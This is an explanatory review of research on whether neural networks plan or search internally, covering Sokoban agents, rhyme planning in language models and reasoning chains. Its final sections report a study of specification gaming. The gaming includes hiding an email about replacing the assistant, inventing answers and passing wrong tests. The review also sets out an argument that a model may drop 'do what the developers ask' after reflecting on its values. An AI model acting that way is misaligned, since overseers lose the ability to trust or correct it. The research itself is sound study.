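Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, developed the same kinds of path channels, extension kernels and inhibition between directions, so training this design on this game regularly produces the procedure. It also appears early, since the inhibition was in place after about 1% of training.

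The account is incomplete, because Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't label 21 channels or explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another. The network plans for each box separately, which may be why it can fail on simple conflicts. In one level, it tried endlessly to put two boxes on the same target.

### What scores the competing routes

The network's kernels generate candidate routes, and the values in its path channels determine which route it selects. Targets support positive values, walls produce negative ones, and the kernels spread both along a route. Taufeeque and colleagues compare this mechanism to a value function because the network usually selects the route with higher values.

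But these values don't measure what training rewarded. The network loses points for each step, so a shorter route scores higher, but the path channels don't record a route's length. The network usually takes the shorter route only because routes grow a few squares at a time and the shorter one tends to connect first.

To separate how quickly a route connects from how long it is, the researchers started the network with two partly built routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7. When each had two squares left, the network chose the longer route, because its final straight stretch reached the target with a higher value. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, the network chose the shorter route. It therefore chooses by a proxy with a value error, but the error is harmless in normal play, where both routes start from nothing.

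The same researchers have changed their view of whether this counts as search. In 2024 they had found no separate values for different plans, so they concluded, with low confidence, that the network didn't search. After finding the path channels, they called the network a mesa-optimizer. In their slides for a 2026 conference talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, they were a little more careful, saying they could identify "sort of a value function".

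The evidence that the network plans is much stronger than the evidence that it has an objective of its own. It represents competing partial routes, drops some and acts on the rest. No one has found a separate representation of the goal that a researcher could read or replace. The preference for boxes on targets is spread across the weights that start, extend and suppress routes. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* makes a similar point about a simpler network that preceded this research. That network can connect any two points in a maze, so it is technically a learned optimizer, but its range of goals is too narrow to reveal much about more capable learned optimizers.

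### How far the plans extend

The network trained only on boards of 10 × 10 squares, including the outer walls. To run it on larger boards, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced its final stage, which accepts only that size, with a small probe that reads the next move. The network then solved some levels three to four times larger in area. But it solved simple zigzag corridors only up to 15 × 15 squares, and failed on larger ones however much computing time it had.

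The 2025 study found that this happens because the values in the path channels fade as a route grows, and a route can't extend more than about 10 to 15 squares from its starting point. A plan can still be readable 50 steps ahead because those steps include several boxes and the walks between them.

The network hit the same limit on the level with the dead end, which it solved at 20 × 20 squares but not at 30 × 30 or 40 × 40. Multiplying the weights that maintain and update the stored state by 1.2 kept the values from fading so soon, and the network then solved the 40 × 40 version without further training. With a factor of 1.4, the plan got stuck in a loop and values elsewhere on the board changed chaotically. The procedure is more general than the network's original performance suggested, but the size of board it can handle depends on weights that training had tuned for small boards.

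More thinking can also hurt performance. The network could solve one level with up to 16 idle steps but not with 32 or more, while another level needed 128. Extra steps could hurt because the network overestimates the value of some routes, or because it runs for longer than was ever useful during training.

### What the training method leaves open

Model-free training usually produces an amortized policy, but it rewards good moves regardless of how the network finds them. Planning was a good way to find them in Sokoban, so training produced a planner. Even if a developer builds no search into a system, the system may learn to search during training.

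The network's design still matters. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a network with more than twice as many parameters but no stored state. Probes could also read a long-term plan in this network, and the plan improved from the early layers to the middle ones. But the network had to rebuild the plan from scratch at every move and couldn't use idle steps. It solved 59.4% of medium-difficulty levels, compared with 76.6% for the recurrent network. This fits Beren Millidge's suggestion that search is easier to develop across repeated passes than within a single pass.

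If the training method doesn't settle the question, someone has to examine the trained system. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) tested whether AI agents could do this by giving a team of them a trained Sokoban network and asking whether it formed internal plans. The agents had no web access and weren't given the results from Bush and colleagues. Over three runs, they recovered an average of 8.33 of the 11 findings, although the underlying models may have been trained on the published work. The agents were best at using probes to find plans and weaker at using those probes to change the network's behavior. They missed that the network plans both forward and backward.

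## Language models that choose a rhyme before writing the line

A language model writes one token per forward pass, and its basic training rewards it only for predicting the next one. It could therefore write a rhyming couplet by looking for a rhyme only near the end of the second line. It could also choose that line's last word first and write toward it, without writing out any reasoning. The model can keep such a choice in the activations it computes at earlier tokens, which later passes can read.

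### The carrot and the rabbit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model Anthropic released in October 2024, chooses a rhyme before writing the line. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Single neurons in a language model usually respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a more readable stand-in for part of Claude's network. It approximates the neurons' output with 30 million features, of which only a few are active at a time. Many features represent something recognizable, such as a particular word. The researchers then traced how much each active feature raised or lowered the others and the final output. The resulting map, with its weaker links removed, is called a circuit. Because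 the circuit describes the stand-in, the researchers tested it by changing the same features in Claude itself.

Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated both words' features. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude ended the line with "habit" much more often. Injecting a feature for "green" from another poem could also make Claude end the line with that word, although it doesn't rhyme with "grab it". These interventions worked only at the line break. In 25 randomly chosen poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made Claude end the line with that word 70% of the time.

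The words before the ending changed too. The "rabbit" features promoted other features that are active before phrases such as "like a", which helped produce the comparison with a starving animal. With "rabbit" suppressed, Claude wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". After a first line about moonlight, injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". Some results were clumsier, such as a poem about a bot "who tried to be helpful and green".

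Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their method missed the planned words in the other poems or Claude doesn't always plan. They also say their circuits gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published cases were selected from the successes.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) repeated the carrot example on Claude Opus 4.6, a later and more capable model. The researchers trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese", rebuilt the activation from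 both versions of the description, and added the difference to Claude's activations at the line break. "Mouse" and "house" then became the most common endings.

The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. The descriptions can also be wrong. In one example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a description attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a prompt that didn't contain it. The experiment supports the earlier finding, but a single couplet can't show how often Opus 4.6 plans its rhymes.

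### Two conditions for planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set out what a model must do to count as planning without writing the plan down. It needs an internal representation of a future word or concept that meets two conditions:

- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to output that word or concept more than one token later.
- **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to write earlier words that make the target fit.

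Suppose a model completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". It may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may change the answer. That would be forward planning but not backward planning, because the model would have written "is" whatever the capital was.

Reading a future word from the activations with a probe meets neither condition. A probe could predict numbers far ahead in a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, though the task requires no planning. Hanna and Ameisen found a more realistic case when they asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduced a new animal. In Llama-3 8B, a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect) of 0.6 to 0.7.

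They then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, the story switched to the other prompt's animal less than 10% of the time, and usually the animal didn't change. The wording before the animal didn't favor a particular one either, since a phrase like "a small, curious" can come before a fox or almost any other animal.

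### The accountant task

A simple test of both conditions is to complete "Someone who handles financial records is". The likely answer is "accountant", so the model should write "an" first. If the noun comes straight after the article, the ideal probability of writing "an" is

$$P(\text{an})=\sum_{w\ \text{starts with a vowel sound}}P(w)$$

where *P(w)* is the probability that the noun will be *w*. If "accountant" has a probability of 0.7, "auditor" 0.1 and "bookkeeper" 0.2, the model should write "an" 80% of the time. Training on the next word alone therefore gives a model some reason to look one word further ahead.

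Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3, a family of open models, at sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which called for "an". Models of all sizes usually got "a" right, but those with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always predicted "a". The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters did better, and the 14 billion parameter model got over 80% of the "an" cases right.

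The smaller models could often produce the right noun but didn't write earlier words that fit it. In a similar test, models had to finish a sentence about how many animals were left after some went away. Small models gave the right number but used the wrong verb, as in "there are 1 dog".

In the circuits for these tasks, features for the planned word were active before the article. The accountant features activated others that promote "an". To check that they mattered, Hanna and Ameisen made two changes:

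- **Ablation:** where the model had succeeded, they set the planned word's features to zero. This made the correct "an" less likely.
- **Boosting:** where it had failed, they multiplied those features by five. This made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a", probably because "a" is the default and needs no plan. Boosting randomly chosen features didn't help.

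The accountant features raise the probability of "an" largely through intermediate features that choose the article, rather than through a direct association between the two words. When the researchers boosted the accountant features but held all the other features fixed, the effect was much weaker. This is good evidence of backward planning, though only one word ahead.

The mid-sized models seem to have the same mechanism, but it works less reliably. When they wrongly chose "a", far fewer features for the planned word were active than when they succeeded. The models also did worse at choosing between the Spanish articles *el* and *la*, and changing the planned word's features had little effect in that task.

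### Couplets in Qwen-3

A rhyme requires planning over more words. Hanna and Ameisen gave the same models 985 first lines, and the largest model wrote a rhyming second line about 60% of the time. The researchers also suppressed the features for the original rhyme sound at the end of the first line and boosted those for another sound. In response, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which meets the forward condition.

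The evidence for backward planning was weak. Changing the rhyme altered the words in the middle of the line, but the new words didn't help the line reach the new rhyme. The researchers tested this by removing the last word from the original and altered lines, then having the model finish each one while they continued to steer it toward the new rhyme. The model produced that rhyme about equally often from either line.

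The circuits suggest that the model usually starts the second line without having chosen its last word. Near the end of the line, features that mark an approaching line break direct the model's attention back to the first line's last word. The model then uses that word's rhyme sound to find one that fits. When the researchers activated these features early, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two tokens sooner.

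In a minority of couplets, the largest model seemed to prepare a short phrase, such as "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen also boosted the features for target words such as "night" while the models continued ordinary children's stories. In one story, a girl had originally seen a cat and started to follow it, but with the boost she "saw a cat in the night". Even in the largest model, only 10% of the outputs contained the target word, made sense and had wording adapted to fit it.

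### A broader survey with a different result

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen-3 models, and concluded that all of them plan. They changed the rhyme without training a stand-in network. For each rhyme, they averaged the model's activations at the end of many first lines, then added the difference between two averages to the activation *h* for a new line:

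$$h'=h+1.5\,\big(\bar h_{\text{-ight}}-\bar h_{\text{-ing}}\big)$$

After a first line ending in "wing", the model originally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". After this change, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues took the second line alone, removed its last word and asked the model to fill it in. If the model had written the line to lead to its rhyme, it should choose a word with that rhyme more often than chance, even without seeing the first line. All 23 models did so. Models that were good at rhyming recovered the rhyme about as often from lines written toward a new rhyme as from ordinary lines.

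The two studies disagree partly because their tests set different standards. A line can pass Maar and colleagues' test even if only its last two or three words prepare for the rhyme, as "a golden" does for "light". Hanna and Ameisen required the altered line to suit the new rhyme better than the original line did. Hanna and Ameisen's test may also miss weak preparation, because they kept pushing the model toward the new rhyme while it chose the last word. The results support some preparation shortly before the rhyme, but they don't show that small models organize a whole line around its ending.

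### Where the rhyme is kept

Claude 3.5 Haiku's choice of ending depended on the line break. Ma and Rui checked whether open models also store a rhyme there in *Where's the Plan?* (2026). They call a place in the network a causally active planning site if replacing its activations with those from a different rhyme redirects the ending.

Probes could detect the coming rhyme at the line break, more clearly in larger models. Ma and Rui then copied activations between pairs of prompts. For example, they copied activations from a prompt ending in "dread" into one ending in "doom" and counted how often the new line rhymed with "dread". The table shows results for four of their 14 models when they replaced activations in all layers at one token.

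| Model | Replaced at the rhyme word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break. Replacing the activations at the rhyme word changed the ending up to about layer 30 of its 62 layers, and after that, replacing those at the line break had more effect. Five attention heads carry most of the rhyme information from the rhyme word to the line break. In the other models, the ending continued to depend on the rhyme word itself.

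This agrees with Hanna and Ameisen that a readable future word may play no part in what the model writes, and it extends their account of Qwen-3 to a 32-billion-parameter model. It fits less well with a simple rule that planning grows with scale, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama showed no planning site at the line break. Maar and colleagues likewise found a strong effect at the line break only in Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-2-9B, the latter of which Ma and Rui didn't test.

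How much these experiments prove depends on where the activations are replaced. Replacing them at the rhyme word in an early layer is almost the same as changing the word in the prompt, so it would also affect a model that looks up the rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line. A line break has no sound, so an effect from replacing activations there shows that the model moved the rhyme information to that position before writing the line.

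Even Gemma-3-27B may only be copying the rhyme sound. The evidence from Haiku is stronger because its features represented "rabbit", a word that isn't in the prompt. Ma and Rui measured only the endings, so their results don't show whether Gemma also prepares the words before the rhyme. They used five pairs of prompts for this comparison, and they don't know why Gemma-3-27B differs from the other models.

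### Candidates without a known scorer

None of these studies found a language model scoring alternative lines and keeping the best. The closest evidence is that "rabbit" and "habit" were active together in Haiku, and that the model often ended the line with "habit" when the researchers suppressed "rabbit". The model therefore had more than one candidate, and "rabbit" may have been stronger simply because both the rhyme and the carrot supported it. Nobody has identified a separate part of the network that predicts how good each finished line would be.

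The Sokoban network gives better evidence of comparing options, because researchers watched one route suppress another and changed the outcome by editing the values along a route. In language models, researchers have shown commitment to a target and some preparation for it, usually over a few words. An amortized policy can do this if training has taught it which endings and phrases go together, so this behavior gives no particular reason to expect the kind of search that seeks out a scorer's largest errors.

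These findings don't set an upper limit on what current frontier models can do, since those models solve harder problems without written reasoning. Hanna and Ameisen's circuits stop at 14 billion parameters because the stand-in networks they needed didn't exist for larger Qwen-3 models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a test of a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. The researchers used a method that estimates which words an activation makes the model likely to say. As Sonnet wrote "crookedly", they found "nine" and then "seven" in successive layers. Sonnet did two steps of arithmetic without writing them down, but this doesn't show that it compared alternatives.

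Training may matter as much as size. In ordinary pretraining, the model always continues from the correct text, so even if it fails to predict "an", it sees "an" before predicting the next word. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this weakens the pressure to plan, and that reinforcement learning could strengthen it because the model has to continue from its own mistakes. The evidence on later training is mixed. Maar and colleagues found stronger signs of planning in models trained to follow instructions, but Hanna and Ameisen found that such training helped Qwen-3 choose between "is" and "are" while making it slightly worse at choosing between "a" and "an". Neither study isolated the effect of reinforcement learning.

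## Whether a chain of thought is a search

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, in which they may try an approach, find that it fails and start another. This looks like search, although the model is still only writing one token after another.

### How reasoning models are trained

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero. Each round of training had three steps:

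1. The model wrote 16 answers to a question, each with a chain of thought and a final result.
2. A fixed rule rewarded the answers whose final result was correct. For math it compared the result with the known solution, and for code it ran tests. A second reward went to answers that kept the reasoning separate from the result.
3. Training compared each answer's reward *rᵢ* with the others in its group, and made the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely.

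The size of the adjustment depends on

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If four of the 16 answers are correct and only correctness counts, each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

The reward rule did not score how the model reasoned, so nobody told R1-Zero to check its work or change course. Over 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on AIME 2024, a US high school math competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of thought grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its reasoning and tried other approaches. DeepSeek trained its main model, R1, in several more stages, using methods that included example conversations and reward models for helpfulness and safety.

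At the level of tokens, a model that writes a chain of thought is an amortized policy. No program outside the network lists or ranks alternatives when it answers. The open question is whether the model carries out a search in the text it writes.

### One puzzle, two methods

Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, used DeepSeek's recipe to train a small model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Asked to make 28 from 20, 14 and 40, the model made five attempts:

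| Attempt | Model's verdict | What happens, read as a search |
|---|---|---|
| 40 − 14 − 20 = −10 | not 28 | Proposes 40 − 14 as a start, evaluates one ending and rejects it |
| 40 − 14 + 20 = 46 | not 28 | Returns to 40 − 14 and tries another ending |
| 40 + 14 − 20 = 34 | not 28 | Abandons 40 − 14 and proposes a new start |
| 40 + 14 + 20 = 74 | not 28 | Returns to 40 + 14 and tries another ending |
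| 40 × 14 ÷ 20 = 28 | this works | Abandons 40 + 14, tries a third start, accepts the result and stops |

The order of the steps resembles a depth-first search, which follows one branch until it fails and then goes back to the last choice. But the first result is wrong because the model took 40 − 14 to be 10. On the next line, it got 26 for the same subtraction. A search program would have computed it once and stored it. The error didn't change the outcome here, because the right result, 6, isn't 28 either. The same error on the last line would have made the model reject a solution.

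Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, gave the bookkeeping to an ordinary program. It asks a language model to propose next steps, then asks it to rate each resulting position as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The program keeps the highest-rated positions and repeats the process from there. On the same puzzle, the first round might include these steps:

| First step | Numbers left | Rating |
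|---|---|---|
| 40 − 14 = 26 | 20, 26 | impossible |
| 40 + 14 = 54 | 20, 54 | impossible |
| 40 × 14 = 560 | 20, 560 | sure, because 560 ÷ 20 = 28 |
| 40 ÷ 20 = 2 | 2, 14 | sure, because 2 × 14 = 28 |

The language model still makes the proposals and scores them, and it can get either wrong. But the program makes sure every proposal is scored and keeps the ones with the highest scores. In the chain of thought, the model has to do this itself.

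Yao and colleagues tested tree of thoughts on the Game of 24, in which the player must make 24 from four numbers using arithmetic. On 100 fairly hard puzzles, GPT-4 solved 4% with an ordinary chain of thought and 74% with tree of thoughts when it kept five positions per step. About 60% of the ordinary chains had already failed after the first step, and a chain that never goes back can't recover from that.

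### Why DeepSeek dropped tree search

DeepSeek also tried to build R1 with an explicit search modeled on AlphaGo and AlphaZero. It split answers into smaller parts, used Monte Carlo tree search with a trained value model to find solutions, and trained both the language model and the value model on the results.

DeepSeek tried to reproduce AlphaGo's training loop with text, but the method didn't scale, for two reasons. First, a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, whereas a chess position usually offers a few dozen moves. DeepSeek capped the number of continuations from each point, but the search could then get stuck on mediocre solutions. Second, a value model guided every step of the search, and it was hard to train one that scored unfinished reasoning accurately.

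DeepSeek also gave up on process rewards, which score each step of a solution. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and it is harder to judge whether a step is correct. Labels from other models were not good enough, and people can't label steps at the scale required. DeepSeek found that using a learned scorer in large-scale training makes reward hacking likely, and that retraining the scorer takes extra resources.

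DeepSeek notes that these failures don't show the methods can't work. A value model still helped at inference time, and process rewards were good at ranking finished answers. The resulting system had no separate learned scorer for its reasoning. During training, a fixed rule scored the final results, and the model itself evaluated the intermediate steps.

### The case that it is search

R1 used more tokens on harder problems: fewer than 100 on questions like 1 + 1, under 7,000 on simple competition problems and over 18,000 on the hardest. A search that continues until it finds a solution would also take longer on harder problems, but a fixed rule of thumb would not.

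The checks in the text also correspond to a mechanism inside the model, at least in Countdown. Lee and colleagues found attention heads in their model that attend to the target number when the model reaches a correct result. Disabling as few as three of its 576 heads stopped the model from recognizing correct solutions. Adding a vector to its activations could also make it label a wrong attempt as correct. The words "not 28" therefore reflect a comparison that the model actually makes, and that affects what it does next.

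There is reason to expect reinforcement learning to produce backtracking. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) models a chain of thought as a walk through a graph toward a goal. A model trained only on perfect solutions never encounters a dead end, so it may not learn how to leave one, and its search can take exponentially long. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts, which run into dead ends, and the model learns to back out of them efficiently.

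A model that accurately imitates a search procedure is carrying out the search, just as someone who copies the steps of long division on new numbers is dividing. Skeptics object that a reasoning model only imitates search, but how faithfully it carries out the procedure matters more. Researchers have trained models on depth-first searches written out as text, including every dead end and return. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) found that, after reinforcement learning, one such Countdown model made a different number of mistakes from the depth-first program on each puzzle, so it had moved beyond copying the program's strategy.

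### The case that it imitates search badly

Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, call an exploration systematic if every move is legal, it reaches a goal, and every step helps to find a goal or rule out a possibility. The reasoning models of early 2025 did not meet this standard. Given 12, 13, 2 and 8 in the Game of 24, one model kept retrying 12 + 13 − 8 + 2, which makes 19, not 24. Another switched back and forth about 90 times between two failed ideas, until it ran out of tokens.

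Small omissions matter more as problems get deeper. Suppose a puzzle requires *d* decisions and has *m* solutions, and at each decision after the first the model keeps the branch leading to a given solution with probability *q*. Treating the solutions as independent, it finds at least one with probability

$$1-\left(1-q^{\,d-1}\right)^m$$

With *q* = 0.9 and ten solutions, that is over 99.9% for five decisions, 77% for 20 and 6% for 50. A model can therefore look thorough on a benchmark of short problems and fail badly on long ones. When Lu and colleagues asked six models to list every distinct ordering of a set of items, all of them, including OpenAI's o3, listed a smaller share as the set grew. Current models solve far harder problems but still have nothing that guarantees coverage.

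R1 has the same weakness in a milder form. It solved 79.8% of the AIME 2024 problems in a single attempt, but 90.0% with 64 attempts at each. Some of its single chains of thought therefore missed solutions it could find.

Many explicit searches don't guarantee that they will cover every option, which weakens the objection that a chain of thought isn't a search because it lacks that guarantee. Beam search discards good translations, and AlphaGo Zero never examines most lines of play. But these programs keep exact records of what they have tried and how it scored, whereas a model using a chain of thought can track these only as well as it reads its own text.

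### Does training add anything new?

Another objection concerns what reinforcement learning contributes. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares reasoning models with their base models using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct.

The trained models solved more problems with one sample, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of samples. On the Minerva math problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 samples. In one training run, single-sample accuracy rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 samples fell.

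A simple case shows how both can happen. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises this to 90% on one and lowers it to zero on the other. Average accuracy rises from 5% to 45%. But with 128 samples per problem, the base model has a 99.9% chance of solving each problem at least once, while the trained model can solve only one of them.

To rule out lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to 25 of the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and for 24 of them found at least one with sound reasoning. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, though they checked this on only two problems. They concluded that this kind of training makes good reasoning more likely without creating new reasoning. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, the computer scientist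 Subbarao Kambhampati similarly says that if the right answer is among a base model's 15 most likely guesses, training can make it the top one.

Later work supports this limit for short training runs but not in general. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model got right only after training, and the base model solved all 29 within 64 samples. Longer training, however, modestly improved reasoning.

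*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) gives a clear counterexample. A 4-billion-parameter model solved none of the test problems from a puzzle family called Manufactoria-HAS in 128 attempts at each, but solved all of them after reinforcement learning in stages.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why ordinary training tends to stay within the base model's reach. If all the sampled answers to a question are wrong, they have the same reward, so every *Aᵢ* is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. They addressed this by showing the model a few worked solutions to problems at or just beyond its limit before each round of reinforcement learning. This raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5. Some of the new reasoning presumably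 came from the teacher that wrote the solutions.

The dispute is about where the ability comes from, which doesn't determine whether a chain of thought is a search. Base models already backtrack in some of their samples, and a model that learned to search in pretraining is still searching. But the results show that training replaces some search with a better policy. A base model may need dozens of attempts and an outside checker to get an answer that the trained model gives on its first try.

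### A model that changes its mind without words

Huginn is an experimental language model that can reason without writing out its steps. It passes its activations through the same four layers repeatedly, much as the Sokoban network does. Its developers varied the number of loops during training, so its output layers can turn the activations after any loop into an answer.

Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, read off these answers after each of 30 loops on 260 multiple-choice questions. The model typically began by giving the four options similar probabilities. It then favored one, often a wrong option related in meaning to the question, and finally either settled on it or switched. When asked how biologists classify starfish, it first favored "fish" and then changed to "echinoderm".

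Cui and Ye counted a case as backtracking if one option led for at least three loops in a row, then a different option led for at least three in a row and became the final answer. Backtracking occurred in 32% of cases, and accuracy was 34% higher in those cases than in the rest. In 72% of the backtracking cases, the abandoned option was the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question. The model also kept revising its probabilities for 54% more loops when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated.

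When the model backtracked, it ended on the correct answer only 52% of the time. If the 34% is a relative difference, accuracy without backtracking was about 39%. The comparison doesn't prove that backtracking caused the improvement. The cases without backtracking include those where the model stuck with a tempting wrong answer, and Cui and Ye did not block backtracking to test its effect.

The study gives good evidence of tentative commitment and revision, but weaker evidence of search. The question supplied all four options, so the model didn't have to generate any. A network that matches words in its early loops and uses more knowledge in later ones would show the same pattern without comparing options in turn. The evidence also comes from a single model with 3.5 billion parameters.

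### Stepping back to the higher goal

Some AI safety researchers argue that long tasks will make models more search-like in a way that matters for their values. Someone who works on a hard problem for months has to notice when an approach is failing, return to the goal it was meant to serve, and choose another approach. They have to do this often enough to avoid getting stuck on one approach, but not so often that they never get far with any. AlphaGo's tree search handles this by moving its visits to another branch when the current one stops looking good.

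The argument continues in three steps:

1. The skill is useful at every level, from a line of algebra to the choice of project, so training on varied tasks should teach it in a very general form.
2. The efficient rule is to step back exactly when reconsidering would change the plan. Doing it earlier wastes time on a plan that stays the same, and doing it later wastes work on a plan that the model will drop.
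3. "Do what the developers ask" may itself be one of the model's plans. If the model would abandon it after reflecting on its own values, the efficient rule tells it to reflect.

Such a model's choice of plan would depend on its own values, and its alignment could fail if it lasts only while the model doesn't examine those values. This danger differs from that of a search finding an overrated plan, because here the search extends to the values used to score plans.

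The argument works only if every step holds, and people are a partial counterexample. They change tactics many times a day but can spend years on a career without asking whether it serves their goals. One reply is that failure prompts people to reconsider their plans, and life plans rarely fail outright. An AI doing difficult research would fail often, sometimes completely, so it would have more reason to question what the work is for.

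Developers might train models to notice recent mistakes quickly but not to revisit their highest goals. Critics answer that this would limit what the models can do, since some failures come from decisions made much earlier. Nobody has shown that models that learn to reconsider their approach to a task will also reconsider their values. Researchers could measure whether models reconsider their approach by copying a model partway through a task, telling the copy to reconsider, and checking whether it changes plan when the original doesn't.

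### Which parts of the definition are met

Explicit search means generating alternatives on the spot, scoring them and keeping the best. Reasoning models clearly generate alternatives and also score them, though unevenly. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, separate proposing steps from controlling them, which includes deciding when to check, branch or go back. They warn that a long chain of thought shows that a model proposed many steps, but length alone doesn't show that it controlled them.

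Of the requirements for a search, reasoning models meet keeping the best option least well. The Countdown model stopped at the first attempt that passed its check. That is as good as finding the maximum in a puzzle where each attempt either works or doesn't. But for a business plan or an essay, accepting the first good option optimizes the score less strongly than comparing a thousand and taking the best.

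When a model judges its own steps, the score lies partly in its text and partly in its activations. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained a probe to estimate the chance that a model will end up with the right answer:

$$V(s_t)=\mathbb{E}\,[\,r\mid s_t\,]$$

Here *sₜ* is the question plus the text so far, and *r* is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The probe needed less than 1% of the values in a layer. Setting those values to zero in a single early layer cut accuracy on math problems from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% but hardly affected recall of facts. Zeroing random values barely changed accuracy on the math problems. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary because the selected values may also be unusually large activations, which a network might need for other reasons.

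If this holds up, the scorer is a learned objective inside the same network that proposes the steps, rather than a separate reward model or a line of code, and developers can only estimate it with probes. In Countdown, the model can check its score against the target number in the prompt. A model judging whether its plan for a company is good has no such target, so it relies on a sense of success that was shaped in training by whatever reward the developers used.

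As with a fallible proof checker, a larger share of the attempts that pass the model's own check are wrong when the problems are harder. A model that keeps looking for a plan it rates higher puts more pressure on its own judgment, and nothing in its design determines when it stops.

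## Whether reasoning models exploit scoring errors more when they think longer

A reasoning model that tries several approaches in its chain of thought may come across one that scores well without doing the task. Using it is specification gaming, also called reward hacking. Reinforcement learning may have rewarded such exploits until they became a habit, or the model may find one on the spot because it had time to look. A rough way to separate these causes is to write

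$$P(\text{exploit})=P(\text{find})\times P(\text{use}\mid\text{find})$$

Longer thinking should raise the chance that a model finds an exploit. It could raise or lower the chance that the model uses an exploit once it finds one, because further reasoning can lead it to justify the exploit or reject it. If thinking longer raised the chance of finding an exploit from 30% to 60% but cut the chance of using it from 50% to 20%, the overall chance of exploitation would fall from 15% to 12%. Training can change both probabilities.

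### Eight environments with a way to cheat

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight environments in which a model can score well by doing something its developers or users don't want.

| Environment | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Withholding a rating link from hostile customers more often than from friendly ones |
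| Data entry | Inventing an answer to a task whose description is missing |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that suggests replacing the assistant |
| Sales | Recording an invalid sale to reach a quota |
| Easy coding problems | Passing every test, including one that expects a wrong answer |
| Hard coding problems | The same, on harder problems |
| Multiple choice with a revealed score | Choosing a wrong answer after being told it will score well |
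| Multiple choice between actions | Choosing a misaligned action that earns a high reward |

Every frontier model tested gamed the specification at least sometimes in most environments. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. Some instructions may have been unclear about the right behavior, but in most environments at least one model rarely gamed the specification, so a model could usually tell what was wanted.

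### What training adds

The researchers also compared four open models with versions that developers had trained further to reason. The gaming rate rose in all four pairs, by 32% to 170%. These are relative increases, so a model that started at 10% would end up between about 13% and 27%. Averaged over the pairs, the rate rose in all but one environment. The increase averaged 301% in the coding environments (which include data entry) and 43% in the others.

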